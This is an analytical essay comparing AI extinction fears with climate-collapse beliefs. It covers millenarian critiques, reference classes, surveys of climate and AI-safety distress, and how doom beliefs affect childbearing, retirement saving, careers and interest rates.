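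Skrimshire, a scholar of religion and politics, thinks "millenarian" need not be an insult. Cohn linked medieval sects with Nazism and Stalinism, but there were peaceful millenarians too. Gerrard Winstanley's Diggers, who rejected violence, occupied common land in England in 1649, expecting the earth to become "a common treasury for all". Skrimshire also cites the philosopher Alberto Toscano, who found that defenders of the existing order had used "fanatic" or "millenarian" against people whose demands most people now think were right, including Nelson Mandela, opponents of slavery and campaigners for women's votes.

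### Deep Adaptation as a spiritual movement

Adrian Ivakhiv, who has studied religion and environmentalism, welcomes the comparison for a different reason. Ivakhiv (2020) argues in *Deep Adaptation & its critics* that the climate crisis may need a spiritual movement and that Bendell has started one. Buddhists begin by recognising that they suffer because they cling to things nobody can keep, and early Christians rejected the values of the society around them. Deep Adaptation's followers likewise begin by giving up the comforting belief that modern life can continue.

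Ivakhiv thinks the movement went wrong by making this change of heart depend on a forecast. To join its Facebook group, people had to affirm that climate-driven social breakdown was "highly likely (or underway)". A group founded on such a claim has to defend it whenever a scientist disagrees, and Ivakhiv took Bendell's defensiveness as a sign that the movement was becoming rigid. He suggests that, whatever the chance of collapse, people ask whether present values deserve to survive.

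This would protect Deep Adaptation from refutation, but it would have to give up much of its practical advice. People can decide to consume less and help their neighbours without a forecast, but they need to know how likely a flood is to decide whether to sell a house on the coast.

### The debunking argument

Critics often move from "this sounds like religion" to "this is probably false" without setting out the steps, which are roughly these:

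1. The belief has the form of a religious apocalypse.
2. Beliefs of that form have been false.
3. So this belief is probably false.

Thelot argues that AI warnings resemble older predictions of apocalypse so closely that they matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse.

The first step is weak because a critic can make almost anything fit the pattern by describing it loosely enough. Thelot's apocalypse has six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. To make AI fit, Thelot takes the prophecy of escape from the body from optimists and the threat of extinction from pessimists, so the fit doesn't require many people to believe all six. Thelot also counts scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment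 as the secular version of divine rescue. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and NASA changed the orbit of a small one in 2022.

For the second step, critics can cite the record of past apocalyptic movements, which The New York Review of Books, discussing Cohn's work, calls a "melancholy record of 100 percent failure". Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, but that can't explain all of those failures, because people would have noticed some of the other predicted events, such as Christ's return in 1844.

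Whether that record applies to climate or AI depends on what one compares them with, a difficulty that statisticians call the reference-class problem. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time, given that it has happened s times in n trials:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With 200 failed apocalypses and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. But one could instead count AI doom among scientists' warnings about new technologies. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and measurements over Antarctica later found severe losses. If, purely for illustration, four out of ten such warnings had proved right, the rule would give the next one a 42% chance. AI doom belongs to both groups,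 and the rule provides no way to choose between them.

A forecast is better judged by the kind of evidence behind it than by the story it tells. Miller relied on scripture, which has no record of predicting dates correctly. McPherson relied on claims about climate feedbacks that scientists could check and found badly exaggerated. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on arguments about how training shapes an AI system's goals. Those arguments may be wrong, but Miller's error isn't evidence against them.

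Defenders of the doomers also reply that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny beginning, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of smuggling the Creation into science. His faith was no reason to reject his theory, which gained support when astronomers found the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe.

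That reply has limits, because the origin of a belief matters when it shows that evidence played no part. Someone who learns that a clock stopped last week should no longer trust it, even if it happens to be right. If people feared AI only because the fear made their lives seem historically important, a motive Dotson thinks draws people to apocalyptic thinking, the number of frightened people would not be evidence about AI. The critic has to show that this happened, which would be hard in the case of Hinton, who worked on neural networks for decades and became alarmed only after the systems improved rapidly.

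### Is the charge fair to AI but not to climate?

A student of philosophy and religion argued on an effective altruism forum that the comparison with religion should lower people's confidence in AI doom but not in climate catastrophe. Climate scientists have made predictions that came true, and they describe a gradual process with known causes. AI researchers, the student wrote, predict a sudden break in history and have often been wrong. In 1973 a British government report by the mathematician James Lighthill found widespread disappointment with 25 years of AI research. Japan's Fifth Generation project cost about $850 million and ended in 1992 without the breakthrough its planners had promised. The student concluded that effective altruists should prioritize climate change over AI alignment, while still worrying about companies that let software run the economy for profit.

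A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years called this treatment asymmetrical, because environmentalists have a strong apocalyptic tradition of their own. The commenter added that many intermediate predictions about both the climate and the speed of AI progress have come true, while neither catastrophe has happened. The student answered that the issue was specific religious content rather than tone, since AI stories contain elements such as a virtual heaven and a single being that remakes the world, which climate science lacks.

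The commenter has the stronger argument, because the student compared the most careful people on one side with the boldest on the other. The IPCC's temperature projections are better compared with measurements of what AI systems can do, and Bendell or McPherson with Yudkowsky. The idea of a virtual heaven comes from Moravec and Kurzweil, so it counts against a promise of paradise more than against a warning of extinction. The record of AI hype has also become weaker evidence, since even the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated AI progress.

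The student was right that physicists can trace each step from carbon dioxide to a hotter planet, while nobody can do the same from a language model to human extinction. This is an important difference in evidence, but it doesn't depend on any link to apocalyptic religion. It also doesn't help Bendell's case, because the steps from a hotter planet to the collapse of society are uncertain too.

### When the danger is real

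A danger can be real and still attract people who respond to it as millenarians would. The sociologist James Hughes (2008) makes this case in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He observes that revolutionary socialists and fascists made millennial promises while claiming to rely on science or the nation instead of prophecy. He thinks similar habits of mind lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risks of new technologies, and to become fatalistic or choose the wrong response. Hughes wants people to recognise these habits so that they can assess the risks better, and he doesn't treat the habits as proof that the risks are imaginary.

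The year 2000 computer problem is a good illustration. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have treated 2000 as 1900. Some Americans expected civilization to collapse and stocked up on food, and some preachers connected the date with the end times. Programmers spent years correcting the code, and little went wrong when the date arrived. Neither the people who stocked up nor those who laughed at them did anything to fix the problem. The bug was real, though experts still disagree about how bad the failures would have been without the corrections.

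On Hughes's approach, the remedies can also be dangerous, because almost any sacrifice can look justified to someone who believes that everything is at stake. The scientist James Lovelock said in 2010 that it might be necessary to put "democracy on hold for a while" to deal with climate change. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. His reasoning would be hard to fault if extinction were the near-certain alternative, but if the risk is 1%, the policy could be more dangerous than the AI. Someone proposing measures like these therefore needs much better evidence than someone proposing safety tests.

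### What would make the comparison informative

A resemblance to religion counts against a warning only if false alarms have it more often than true ones. The rule for changing one's mind is

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of true warnings with the feature ÷ share of false alarms with it)

Critics should look for features that a real danger wouldn't need. Anyone warning of a real global catastrophe has to say that it is global and catastrophic, but doesn't have to promise believers a perfect world afterwards. An example with invented percentages shows why this matters. Suppose someone gives a danger a 10% chance, then notices that the people warning about it say it will come soon and affect everyone. If 80% of true warnings and 90% of false alarms have this feature, the chance falls only to 9%. If the same people also promise believers a perfect world, a feature of 10% of true warnings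 and 50% of false alarms, the chance falls to about 2%.

Evidence about the believers would help too. The charge would be stronger if the people most afraid of AI had earlier feared the year 2000, the end of oil and many other disasters with equal confidence, or if good news about safety never lowered their estimates of the risk. It would be weaker if people without that history became worried after studying the systems, and became less worried when experiments went well.

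Historians could test the comparison. They could collect old warnings, some true and some false, remove the names and dates, and ask readers who didn't know the outcomes to score each one on Cohn's marks. The collection would have to include warnings that people have forgotten because someone acted on them in time. If the false warnings scored much higher than the true ones, a high score would be a good reason to doubt a warning, and critics could put measured percentages into the formula instead of invented ones.

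## The psychological toll

Believing that society or humanity may soon end can hurt people whether or not the belief is true. To measure this harm, researchers have to distinguish several conditions. Worry is repeated thinking about a possible harm. Grief is sorrow over an actual or expected loss. Functioning is impaired when these feelings interfere with sleep, study, work or friendships. A clinical disorder, such as major depression, is a lasting pattern of symptoms serious enough for a clinician to diagnose. A student can worry about the climate every day and still sleep well, and a diver can grieve for a dying reef without being ill. Climate anxiety is not itself a disorder, but according to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* it can become clinically significant when people find their emotions hard to control.

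### Young people and the climate

*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 42% felt grief. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey didn't measure clinical disorders, so it can't show how many respondents had one.

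The participants didn't know the topic before they started, which makes it less likely that the most worried people volunteered. But they could only answer yes, no or "prefer not to say" to the statement about doom. A yes might have meant that they expected extinction, or only that the future looked bleak. The researchers acknowledge that such questions can encourage people to agree. In India, 74% said humanity was doomed, the highest share of any country surveyed, yet 46% also said that climate change made them feel optimistic. In the United States, the figures were 46% and 24%. Some respondents may have had mixed feelings, but others may have said yes to most questions.

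Later American figures are similar. *Hope and Fear* cites a 2023 survey in which 85% of young adults were worried about climate change and 38% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

### What a single survey can't show about cause

Clara Kühner of Leipzig University and her colleagues combined 94 studies of 170,000 people in 27 countries. Giving Compass reports that people with more climate anxiety had lower well-being but also did more about climate change, both by cutting their own emissions and through activism. In *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing*, Gago, Sargisson and Milfont (2024) found a correlation of about −0.30 between the two, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. A correlation of that size means that climate anxiety is associated with about 9% of the variation in well-being.

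Most of this research is cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned each person only once. In *Prevalence of climate anxiety and its association with mental health*, for example, Iraqi adults with more climate anxiety also had more symptoms of depression and general anxiety. Climate anxiety might have caused the symptoms, but depression might also make climate news more frightening, or an anxious temperament might cause both. The link with activism is just as ambiguous, because people who join a campaign will probably read more about the danger, which may make them more anxious.

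Studies that question the same people more than once can rule out some of these explanations. Of the four below, *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) is the British study, and *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (Gordon, Bower and colleagues, 2026) is the Australian one. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* summarises the other two.

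| Participants | First measurement | Later measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,146 British adults aged about 30 | Concern about climate change | Symptoms of depression and anxiety; well-being | Little evidence of an effect |
| 323 Australians aged about 20 | Distress about climate change | Depression, stress, anxiety, sleep, alcohol and drug use | More depression and stress, less drug use, no link with the rest |
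| New Zealanders | Concern about climate change | General psychological distress | Larger increase over a year among the more concerned |
| People in 11 European countries | Worry about climate change | Anxiety | Higher risk among the worried |

The British study is the strongest of those whose methods are described here. Major-Smith and colleagues accounted for each person's earlier mental health, personality, income and education, as well as their parents' mental health. They also chose their method before seeing the mental health results, so they couldn't pick whichever one gave the most striking answer. But only about 420 participants had complete data, so the result depends partly on how the researchers handled the gaps. It also applies to concern, which is much milder than severe anxiety.

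Gordon and colleagues did measure distress, but their scale asked whether climate change made people feel "depressed" and "stressed". Answers to those questions will overlap with any measure of depression and stress, whatever the cause. The Australians had also just been through record bushfires and the start of the pandemic, and those with more symptoms of depression were more distressed about the climate to begin with. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary concern does most people little harm. They also suggest that severe distress may make things worse for people who are already unwell, but the evidence for this is weak.

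### The thinner evidence on AI

Psychiatrists have only begun to study fear of AI. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, distinguishes fear of catastrophe from other kinds, such as fear of losing a job or of failing to keep up with new tools. Jo does not regard any of them as a separate diagnosis and finds only limited evidence that they cause psychiatric symptoms. The questionnaire that many researchers use covers learning to use AI, losing work to it, not understanding it and finding it frightening, according to *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*. It isn't designed to detect fear of extinction, and a high score could come entirely from fear of losing a job.

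Measures of perceived risk don't fill the gap, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 50% may not be distressed by it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recorded how much danger the audience at a talk by Nate Soares perceived, how confident they were and how much priority they thought it deserved, but not whether it upset them.

The most relevant figures on people who work on such risks come from a survey by the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg and his team. He described it in July 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that could do a lot of good. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Very few seemed to have an anxiety or depressive disorder, but 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% had some experience of burnout, 54% reported anxiety or worry, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.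 *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (Hazell, 2026) adds that 32% reported loneliness or isolation, 29% hopelessness or depression, and 22% fear of death.

These percentages don't measure how common such problems are among AI safety researchers. The respondents included people working on animal welfare and other causes, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. "Burnout" could also mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function.

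A commenter on Hazell's post doubted that fear of extinction was the main cause. Young academics also work long hours, compete for status and struggle to find permanent jobs, and in one large survey 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another commenter objected that AI safety should be less stressful because it has more money. Someone replied that many people in the field move between short fellowships and temporary grants. The comparison is rough because a chatbot gathered the academic figures from surveys with different questions. A better study would compare AI safety workers with people in equally demanding and insecure jobs who don't think the world is in danger.

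The rest of the evidence on AI is testimony, which can show that people suffer in a certain way but not how many do. One reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post replied that it had brought them to tears, and guessed that thinking about doom badly hurt 10 to 40% of AI researchers. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, had talked to a couple of therapists with many clients in the field. They described people who feel a constant, low-level sense of emergency, compulsively check the news, and alternate between frantic work and collapse. Therapists mostly meet people who have sought help, so they can't tell how typical this is. The psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude reports in CrisisTalk that he is seeing more patients with anxiety about AI at his Stanford practice, but they fear losing their jobs.

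The climate literature has testimony of this kind too. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* cites a survey in which 57% of child and adolescent psychiatrists had seen young people distressed about the environment. That is a percentage of psychiatrists, so it doesn't show how many such patients each of them had seen.

### Possible causes of distress

People who fear either catastrophe often feel that they can't control it. In the survey by Hickman and colleagues, 56% of young people felt powerless. AI safety workers have more chance of affecting the outcome they fear, which can make them feel guilty about not doing more and make it hard to take time off. In Greenberg's survey, 56% reported guilt, and one respondent explained that because the need is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

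Both groups also describe feeling isolated from people who don't share their fear. Of the young people who talked to others about climate change, 48% said someone had ignored or dismissed them. One of Hazell's commenters wrote that outside the San Francisco Bay Area and perhaps Washington, people worried about AI get little support or understanding from those around them.

Hickman and colleagues put much of the blame on governments. Young people who felt betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts about the future, even compared with others who were equally worried. But the figures on daily life fit this explanation poorly. Impaired functioning had a correlation of 0.25 with feeling betrayed by governments and 0.21 with feeling reassured by them. If government inaction were the main cause of impairment, reassured people should have reported less of it. Differences between countries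 might explain the result, as might respondents who tended to agree with every statement. There is no similar measurement for AI safety workers, some of whom work for the companies whose products they fear.

Constant exposure to the subject may add to the distress. According to Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety?*, Kühner's team found more climate anxiety among people who regularly deal with climate information, such as scientists, journalists and teachers. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay from August 2026, describes a more complete immersion at Constellation, a Bay Area workplace for people from many AI safety organisations, where its author spent that summer. People there discussed AI over lunch, went home to housemates who worked on it and saw the same people at evening events. One newcomer, who already found it hard to separate work from private life,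 burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career. The author also values the company of people who understand the work, and suspects other intense professions may have the same problems.

### What people have tried

At climate cafés, people meet informally to talk about how climate change makes them feel, without having to agree on a plan of action. The meetings could relieve loneliness without reducing anxiety, so a trial would have to measure the two separately. Some activist groups treat burnout as a threat to their campaigns. A member of Scientist Rebellion, a protest group of scientists, wrote in reply to Yudkowsky's post that despair had left some members unable to act. The group had responded by running training and events and looking for kinds of activism that people could keep up for a decade. The member said this was working but gave no figures.

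Rethink Wellbeing, a charity, runs groups in which trained peers rather than therapists teach the methods of cognitive behavioural therapy. Its operations lead wrote under Hazell's post that participants in earlier groups seemed to gain four to eight productive hours a week. She mentioned no comparison group, and some participants would have improved anyway, since people often join such programmes when they feel at their worst. Low demand may also be a problem. A coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years reported only about a dozen inquiries outside conferences, even though one directory lists 80 providers.

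Therapists may also have to change their usual methods. In cognitive behavioural therapy, an anxious client often examines the evidence for a fear, such as the belief that a friend who hasn't replied must be angry. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for someone who has spent years studying the evidence on AI and still finds it alarming. Jo suggests alternatives, including therapy focused on acceptance or finding meaning, but calls for clinical studies of how patients respond to treatment.

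To limit what he reads, Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and he advises people in AI to choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He compares compulsive checking to the habits of a friend who is afraid of flying. The friend studies the forecast before every trip and cancels if the weather looks doubtful. After many safe flights he is still afraid, because he has learned only that flying is safe if he keeps checking. This is a plausible account of why anxiety lasts, but Greenberg reports no test of it on people who fear AI.

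Many people recommend action as a cure for climate anxiety. Major-Smith and colleagues checked whether concern did less harm to people who had changed their own behaviour because of climate change, or who believed that such changes made a difference. They found little evidence of either. The changes they counted were personal measures such as flying less and eating less meat. Campaigning with others might help more, since it also provides company, but they didn't test that.

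### Reasonable fear and amplified fear

Hickman and colleagues argue that climate anxiety is a rational response to danger, because anxiety makes people look for information and solutions. They worry that treating the anxiety as an individual's problem distracts from what governments should do. Others put more blame on how people talk about the danger. Ritchie, in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, wants to replace the story of doom that young people hear. The Constellation essay suggests that a fear may be harder to put aside when the people around you share it.

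Both views can be right, because a fear can begin with good reasons and then grow through repetition. Greenberg notes that most alarming articles about AI only remind readers of a danger they already knew about. When Rodriguez asked him how much anxiety such large risks warrant, he described what constant alarm does to the body. He said that even an Olympic athlete who cares only about winning rests, because training at full effort every day leads to injury. On this view, feeling afraid all day may not help a person even if they are right about the size of the danger.

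Fear of global catastrophe is also older than either movement. In *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), Greenberg recalls that his grandfather expected the Nazis to take over the world, and that people in the early 1960s were deeply afraid of nuclear war. Those fears were reasonable at the time, even though neither happened.

How reasonable the distress is also depends on what people believe. A teacher could honestly tell a teenager who thinks climate change has doomed humanity that the IPCC does not forecast this, and so relieve part of her fear without playing down floods or famine. Someone frightened of AI is harder to reassure because experts' estimates of the danger range from negligible to close to certain.

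## Children, retirement savings and careers

Someone who expects society to collapse or humanity to die out within a few decades has reason to reconsider having children, saving for retirement and training for a long career. Surveys mostly record what people say they will do. Fewer studies check what people later did, and the two kinds of evidence conflict on decisions about having children.

### What people say about having children

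Hickman and colleagues surveyed people aged 16 to 25, and four in ten said that climate change made them hesitant to have children, according to the World Economic Forum (2021). But most of them would not have to decide for years.

Older Americans who don't expect to have children usually give reasons other than climate change. When Pew Research Center asked childless adults in 2021, 56% of those who thought they were unlikely to become parents said they didn't want to. Deseret News' *More childless U.S. adults say they'll likely never have kids, survey finds* (2021) reports that 5% of those who gave some other reason named the environment and climate change. When Pew asked again in 2024, 47% of childless adults under 50 thought they were unlikely to have children, up 10 points since 2018, according to Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024). Of these, 57% didn't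 want any, 38% cited the state of the world apart from the environment, 36% said they couldn't afford a child, and about a quarter cited the environment. This last figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% from 2021, because people could now give several reasons. Those who simply didn't want children could also cite the environment.

Climate concern can also put people off parenthood without any belief in doom. In one survey of 607 Americans who were already weighing climate change in decisions about having children, about 60% were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having a child, and 96% about how their children would fare in a hotter world. Only the second worry is about a terrible future. People who stay childless to reduce emissions presumably think that reducing them still helps.

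The British musician Blythe Pepino founded BirthStrike for people who had decided not to have children because of the climate crisis. *Pregnancy intentions of young women in Canada* mentions it alongside two similar movements, Conceivable Future and No Future No Children. BirthStrike's members wanted to show how frightened they were, but the organisers closed it in 2020, largely because outsiders kept mistaking it for a campaign to reduce the population. The group's membership was tiny, so it is weak evidence about birth rates.

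### What happens to births

The best evidence that environmentalists have fewer children comes from Britain. In *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*, Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood (2024) followed 1,972 childless adults for six years, during which about 24% had a child. They scored each person on habits such as switching off lights, taking their own bags to the shops and flying less. A score one standard deviation above the average was associated with a 2.5-percentage-point lower chance of having a child, after adjusting for age, income, marriage, health and optimism. The widely quoted result is that an unconcerned person is about 50% more likely to have a child than a committed environmentalist (29% versus 19%). This compares people at the far ends of the scale, where the sample had only 23 and 35 people.

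People's beliefs about the climate predicted later births much less well than their green habits did. Powdthavee and his colleagues combined answers on whether climate change was beyond control, whether a major environmental disaster was coming soon and several similar questions. The combined score had no clear relationship with later births. Because it mixes fatalism with other opinions, it can't show what the fatalists in particular did. But if fear of collapse were stopping many people from becoming parents, opinions about the climate should matter at least as much as habits involving shopping bags. People with green habits may also want more freedom, or hold other values that lead to smaller families.

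Some childless environmentalists may only be delaying parenthood. In *Do Environmentalists Forgo Parenthood?*, Ivanova and Rüttenauer (2025) followed about 20,000 people between 2009 and 2022. The gap in parenthood between strong and weak environmentalists grew from age 25 to 35, then narrowed by 42. A six-year study of people in their late twenties would count many of these later parents as childless.

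News coverage might also matter for some people. *Climate change narratives and first birth in the UK* (Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) counted each month's climate stories in the Guardian and the Sun. When coverage was heavy, first births were less likely among people who wanted to do more for the environment, but not among others. Expecting climate change to harm the country in the long run made no significant difference. This is a working paper, and all three British studies use the same household survey, so they don't independently confirm one another.

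Outside Britain, the link between environmental concern and having children is weaker. In *Too worried about the environment to have children?*, Peters, Striessnig and colleagues (2025) used German records from 1984 to 2020 and found that teenagers and young adults with major environmental concerns were about as likely as their peers to be parents by 40. Among people born before 1970, those with major concerns had their first child at a 23% lower rate, but that generation grew up with dying forests and Chernobyl rather than climate protests. Among those born since 1990, worried people may have their first child at a higher rate, though the numbers are too small to be sure. In *Attitudes towards childbearing, population, and the environment*, Jylhä, Kolk and Fairbrother (2025) analysed a survey of about 8,000 people in Sweden and found little evidence of a notable link between environmental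 concern and births.

It is too early to dismiss people's stated intentions about having children. Population Europe describes research in Finland, Estonia and Sweden in which people who were very worried about the climate more often intended to have no children, and says that a firm intention to stay childless almost perfectly predicts the outcome. *Climate and the Crib* (2023), a report by the Canadian think tank Cardus, suggests that people more often use the worry to justify a delay they would have chosen anyway. It found that women were likely to end up with fewer children than they wanted, whether or not they worried about the climate. The young people surveyed by Hickman and colleagues are now 21 to 30, so nobody can yet say how many of the four in ten who were hesitant about having children will stay childless.

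None of these studies asked about AI, so the evidence there comes from individuals. In 2023, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about a third and became a father of twins. This isn't necessarily inconsistent. A parent who fears climate change may picture a child growing up with heat and shortages, while a parent who fears a sudden AI takeover may picture a happy childhood that ends too early. Some people would consider that life well worth starting. Having another child also adds to carbon emissions, but it doesn't bring superintelligence any closer.

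### Why some people don't pay into a pension

Nate Soares of MIRI says in *The AI doomers are getting doomier* that he doesn't pay into a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says in the same article that he doesn't pay into one either, because he expects everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw the money, if people are still here.

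Hendrycks had given another reason two years earlier, in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. He thought the long-run chance of a catastrophe, such as a war fought with AI, was substantial, and he wanted to be able to get at his money if one happened. These reasons lead to different behaviour. Someone who expects everyone to die, or machines to supply everything, has no reason to save. Someone who fears a crisis he might survive should still save, but keep the money where he can reach it.

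The economist Anton Korinek, who studies AI at the University of Virginia, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they weren't saving for their two children's college because they expected AI to be smarter than most people by then. They had spent some money on an extra, very expensive holiday instead. Sharon Korinek, who used to do financial work for companies, hadn't gone back to an office job because she no longer saw the point.

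*Rational retirement plans*, a forum post that drew a long discussion, argues that nobody should save for anything more than 20 years away. Its author expects superintelligence within that time. If it kills everyone, the post argues, savings will be wasted, and if it goes well, technology will make a good life so cheap that a dollar a month might pay for it.

Most people who replied disagreed, arguing that the forecast might be wrong and that reaching old age with no savings is miserable. Savings are also useful well before retirement, for instance during unemployment after losing a job to automation, or during a few years of unpaid work one thinks important. One commenter imagined a period when AI can cure most diseases but rich people get treated first. Another pointed out that many American employers match their staff's contributions, so refusing to contribute amounts to a pay cut. If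 an employer matches each dollar in full, a worker who later leaves the job can withdraw both dollars, pay the 10% penalty for early withdrawal and still have $1.80 before tax. Contributing can therefore make sense even for someone who expects the world to end in ten years, provided they withdraw the money after five.

### How much should a pessimist save?

A small model shows how far a belief in doom should change a person's savings. Suppose that life has two equal periods, work and retirement. A worker earns 1 in the first, saves a share s and has no other income in the second. She cares about both periods equally, and each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction, which economists express with a logarithm. There is a probability p that the money will be usable, meaning that she is alive, money still buys things and she still needs it. She chooses s to maximise

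ln(1 − s) + p × ln(s)

At the best choice, moving a little more money from one period to the other gains nothing, so 1/(1 − s) = p/s, and therefore

s = p/(1 + p)

The rate of return doesn't appear, because with logarithmic satisfaction a higher return makes saving more rewarding and less necessary in equal measure.

| Chance that the money will be usable | Share of income saved | Compared with someone certain of the future |
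|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | The same |
| 90% | 47% | 95% as much |
| 80% | 44% | 89% as much |
| 50% | 33% | 67% as much |
| 10% | 9% | 18% as much |

The model's recommended saving rate, half of income, is that high only because the model makes retirement as long as working life, and hardly anyone saves that much. The last column is more useful. It shows that someone who thinks there is an even chance that the money will be worthless should still save two-thirds as much as everybody else. On these assumptions, being penniless in old age is so bad that it is worth insuring against even if the chance of living that long is modest.

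In the model, saving nothing is best only if p, the chance that she can use the money, is zero. If she will also have a later income, such as a state pension, equal to a fraction b of her present pay, the best share to save becomes (p − b)/(1 + p), or zero where that is negative. With a pension worth a fifth of her pay, she should save 40% if she is certain she can use the money, 20% if the odds are even, and nothing if the chance is one in five or less. Hendrycks's expectation of full automation is like a very large b. If machines will give everyone a comfortable living, saving nothing can make sense even for people who aren't sure they will die.

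### Do people who keep saving believe what they say?

The psychologist Paul Bloom has described a computer scientist who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the man avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the belief made no difference to how the man lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have similarly challenged other people who predict doom.

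The charge has some force against someone who forecasts a 99% chance of doom, because on the model's assumptions that person should save almost nothing. It has almost none against Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" or most of the estimates in surveys of AI researchers. A person who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone before she retires should save about 95% as much as if she gave it none, and no outsider would notice the difference. Even somebody near 99% might keep saving because his wife disagrees or because his employer deducts the money from his pay automatically. A campaigner who wants officials to take her seriously also has a reason to live conventionally.

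A decision to stop saving for retirement is also weak evidence of sincerity, because people enjoy spending the money. Giving up a well-paid job is stronger evidence. But people can act on a belief with complete consistency and still be wrong, as Guy McPherson's life shows.

### Why it is hard to bet on doom

In a 2017 bet, Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky got his money first because he couldn't collect after extinction. The bet is in effect a 13-year loan to him at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he won't have to repay if he is right.

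Such bets stay small because the lender has to trust that the borrower will still have the money to repay. The borrower can also lose by being right about the outcome but wrong about the date. If AI kills everyone in 2032, for example, Yudkowsky will already have lost his bet.

Betting against the shares of AI companies is worse, because those companies might make enormous profits until shortly before an AI takeover, and the investor would go bankrupt before being proved right. An investment's value also depends on the type of catastrophe. Gold or farmland might be valuable after a financial collapse, but not after human extinction.

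### What interest rates suggest

Economists have looked for signs of doom in a much bigger market. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in a 2024 working paper that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to transform the economy or to kill everyone. People who expect to be far richer have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, borrowers have to pay more. With the same logarithmic satisfaction as before, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

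impatience + yearly chance of extinction + expected yearly growth in spending

If Soares's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade is taken as 50% and spread evenly, it comes to about 6.7% a year. The American government has paid a real interest rate of about 2% on ten-year loans in recent years. If everyone with money agreed with Soares, that rate would be nearly 9%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes the same argument in an appendix, and takes low rates as a sign that investors didn't expect AI to transform the world by 2043, for better or worse.

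Low rates show that most investors don't share Soares's view, but they are weaker evidence that he is wrong. An investor who foresaw an AI boom could profit by betting on rising rates. One who foresaw extinction would profit only if the rest of the market came to agree while there was still time to spend the money. Even well-informed pessimists therefore have little reason to trade on their view, and rates should be better evidence of a coming boom than of sudden extinction. Some people might also save more as AI advances. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which a household's wealth when advanced AI arrives determines how much of the machines' labour it controls.

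The argument doesn't apply to climate collapse. People who expect to become steadily poorer have a reason to save for the bad years, which pushes interest rates down. If investors believed Jem Bendell's forecast and still trusted banks and governments to repay them, rates might well be low, so low rates are not evidence against it.

### Leaving university or a career

Joshua Clymer was a second-year student of mathematics and computer science at Columbia University when he took a gap year. When he talked to Marketplace in 2023, he was working at the Center for AI Safety and didn't think he would go back to Columbia. He expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades and wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while he still could. A colleague had left Stanford for similar reasons.

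How sensible it was to drop out depends mostly on when superintelligence arrives. If it is five years away, two more years at university use up 40% of the time left to influence it, compared with 5% if it is 40 years away. A graduate might also be more useful than a dropout, which is a reason to stay if there is time. Clymer had told a former classmate that he wouldn't have a job in computer science. That was too gloomy for anyone graduating on schedule, because companies still employed plenty of programmers in 2025. But Clymer gave up less than it might seem, since experience in AI research is valuable even to employers who don't share his fears. He later worked as a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

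McPherson gave up far more. In 2009, still in his forties, he left a tenured professorship and moved to a homestead in New Mexico that could run without mains electricity or water, because he expected industrial civilization to fail. Few academics who leave a permanent post in mid-career get another. Most of the period in which he expected to need the homestead has now passed.

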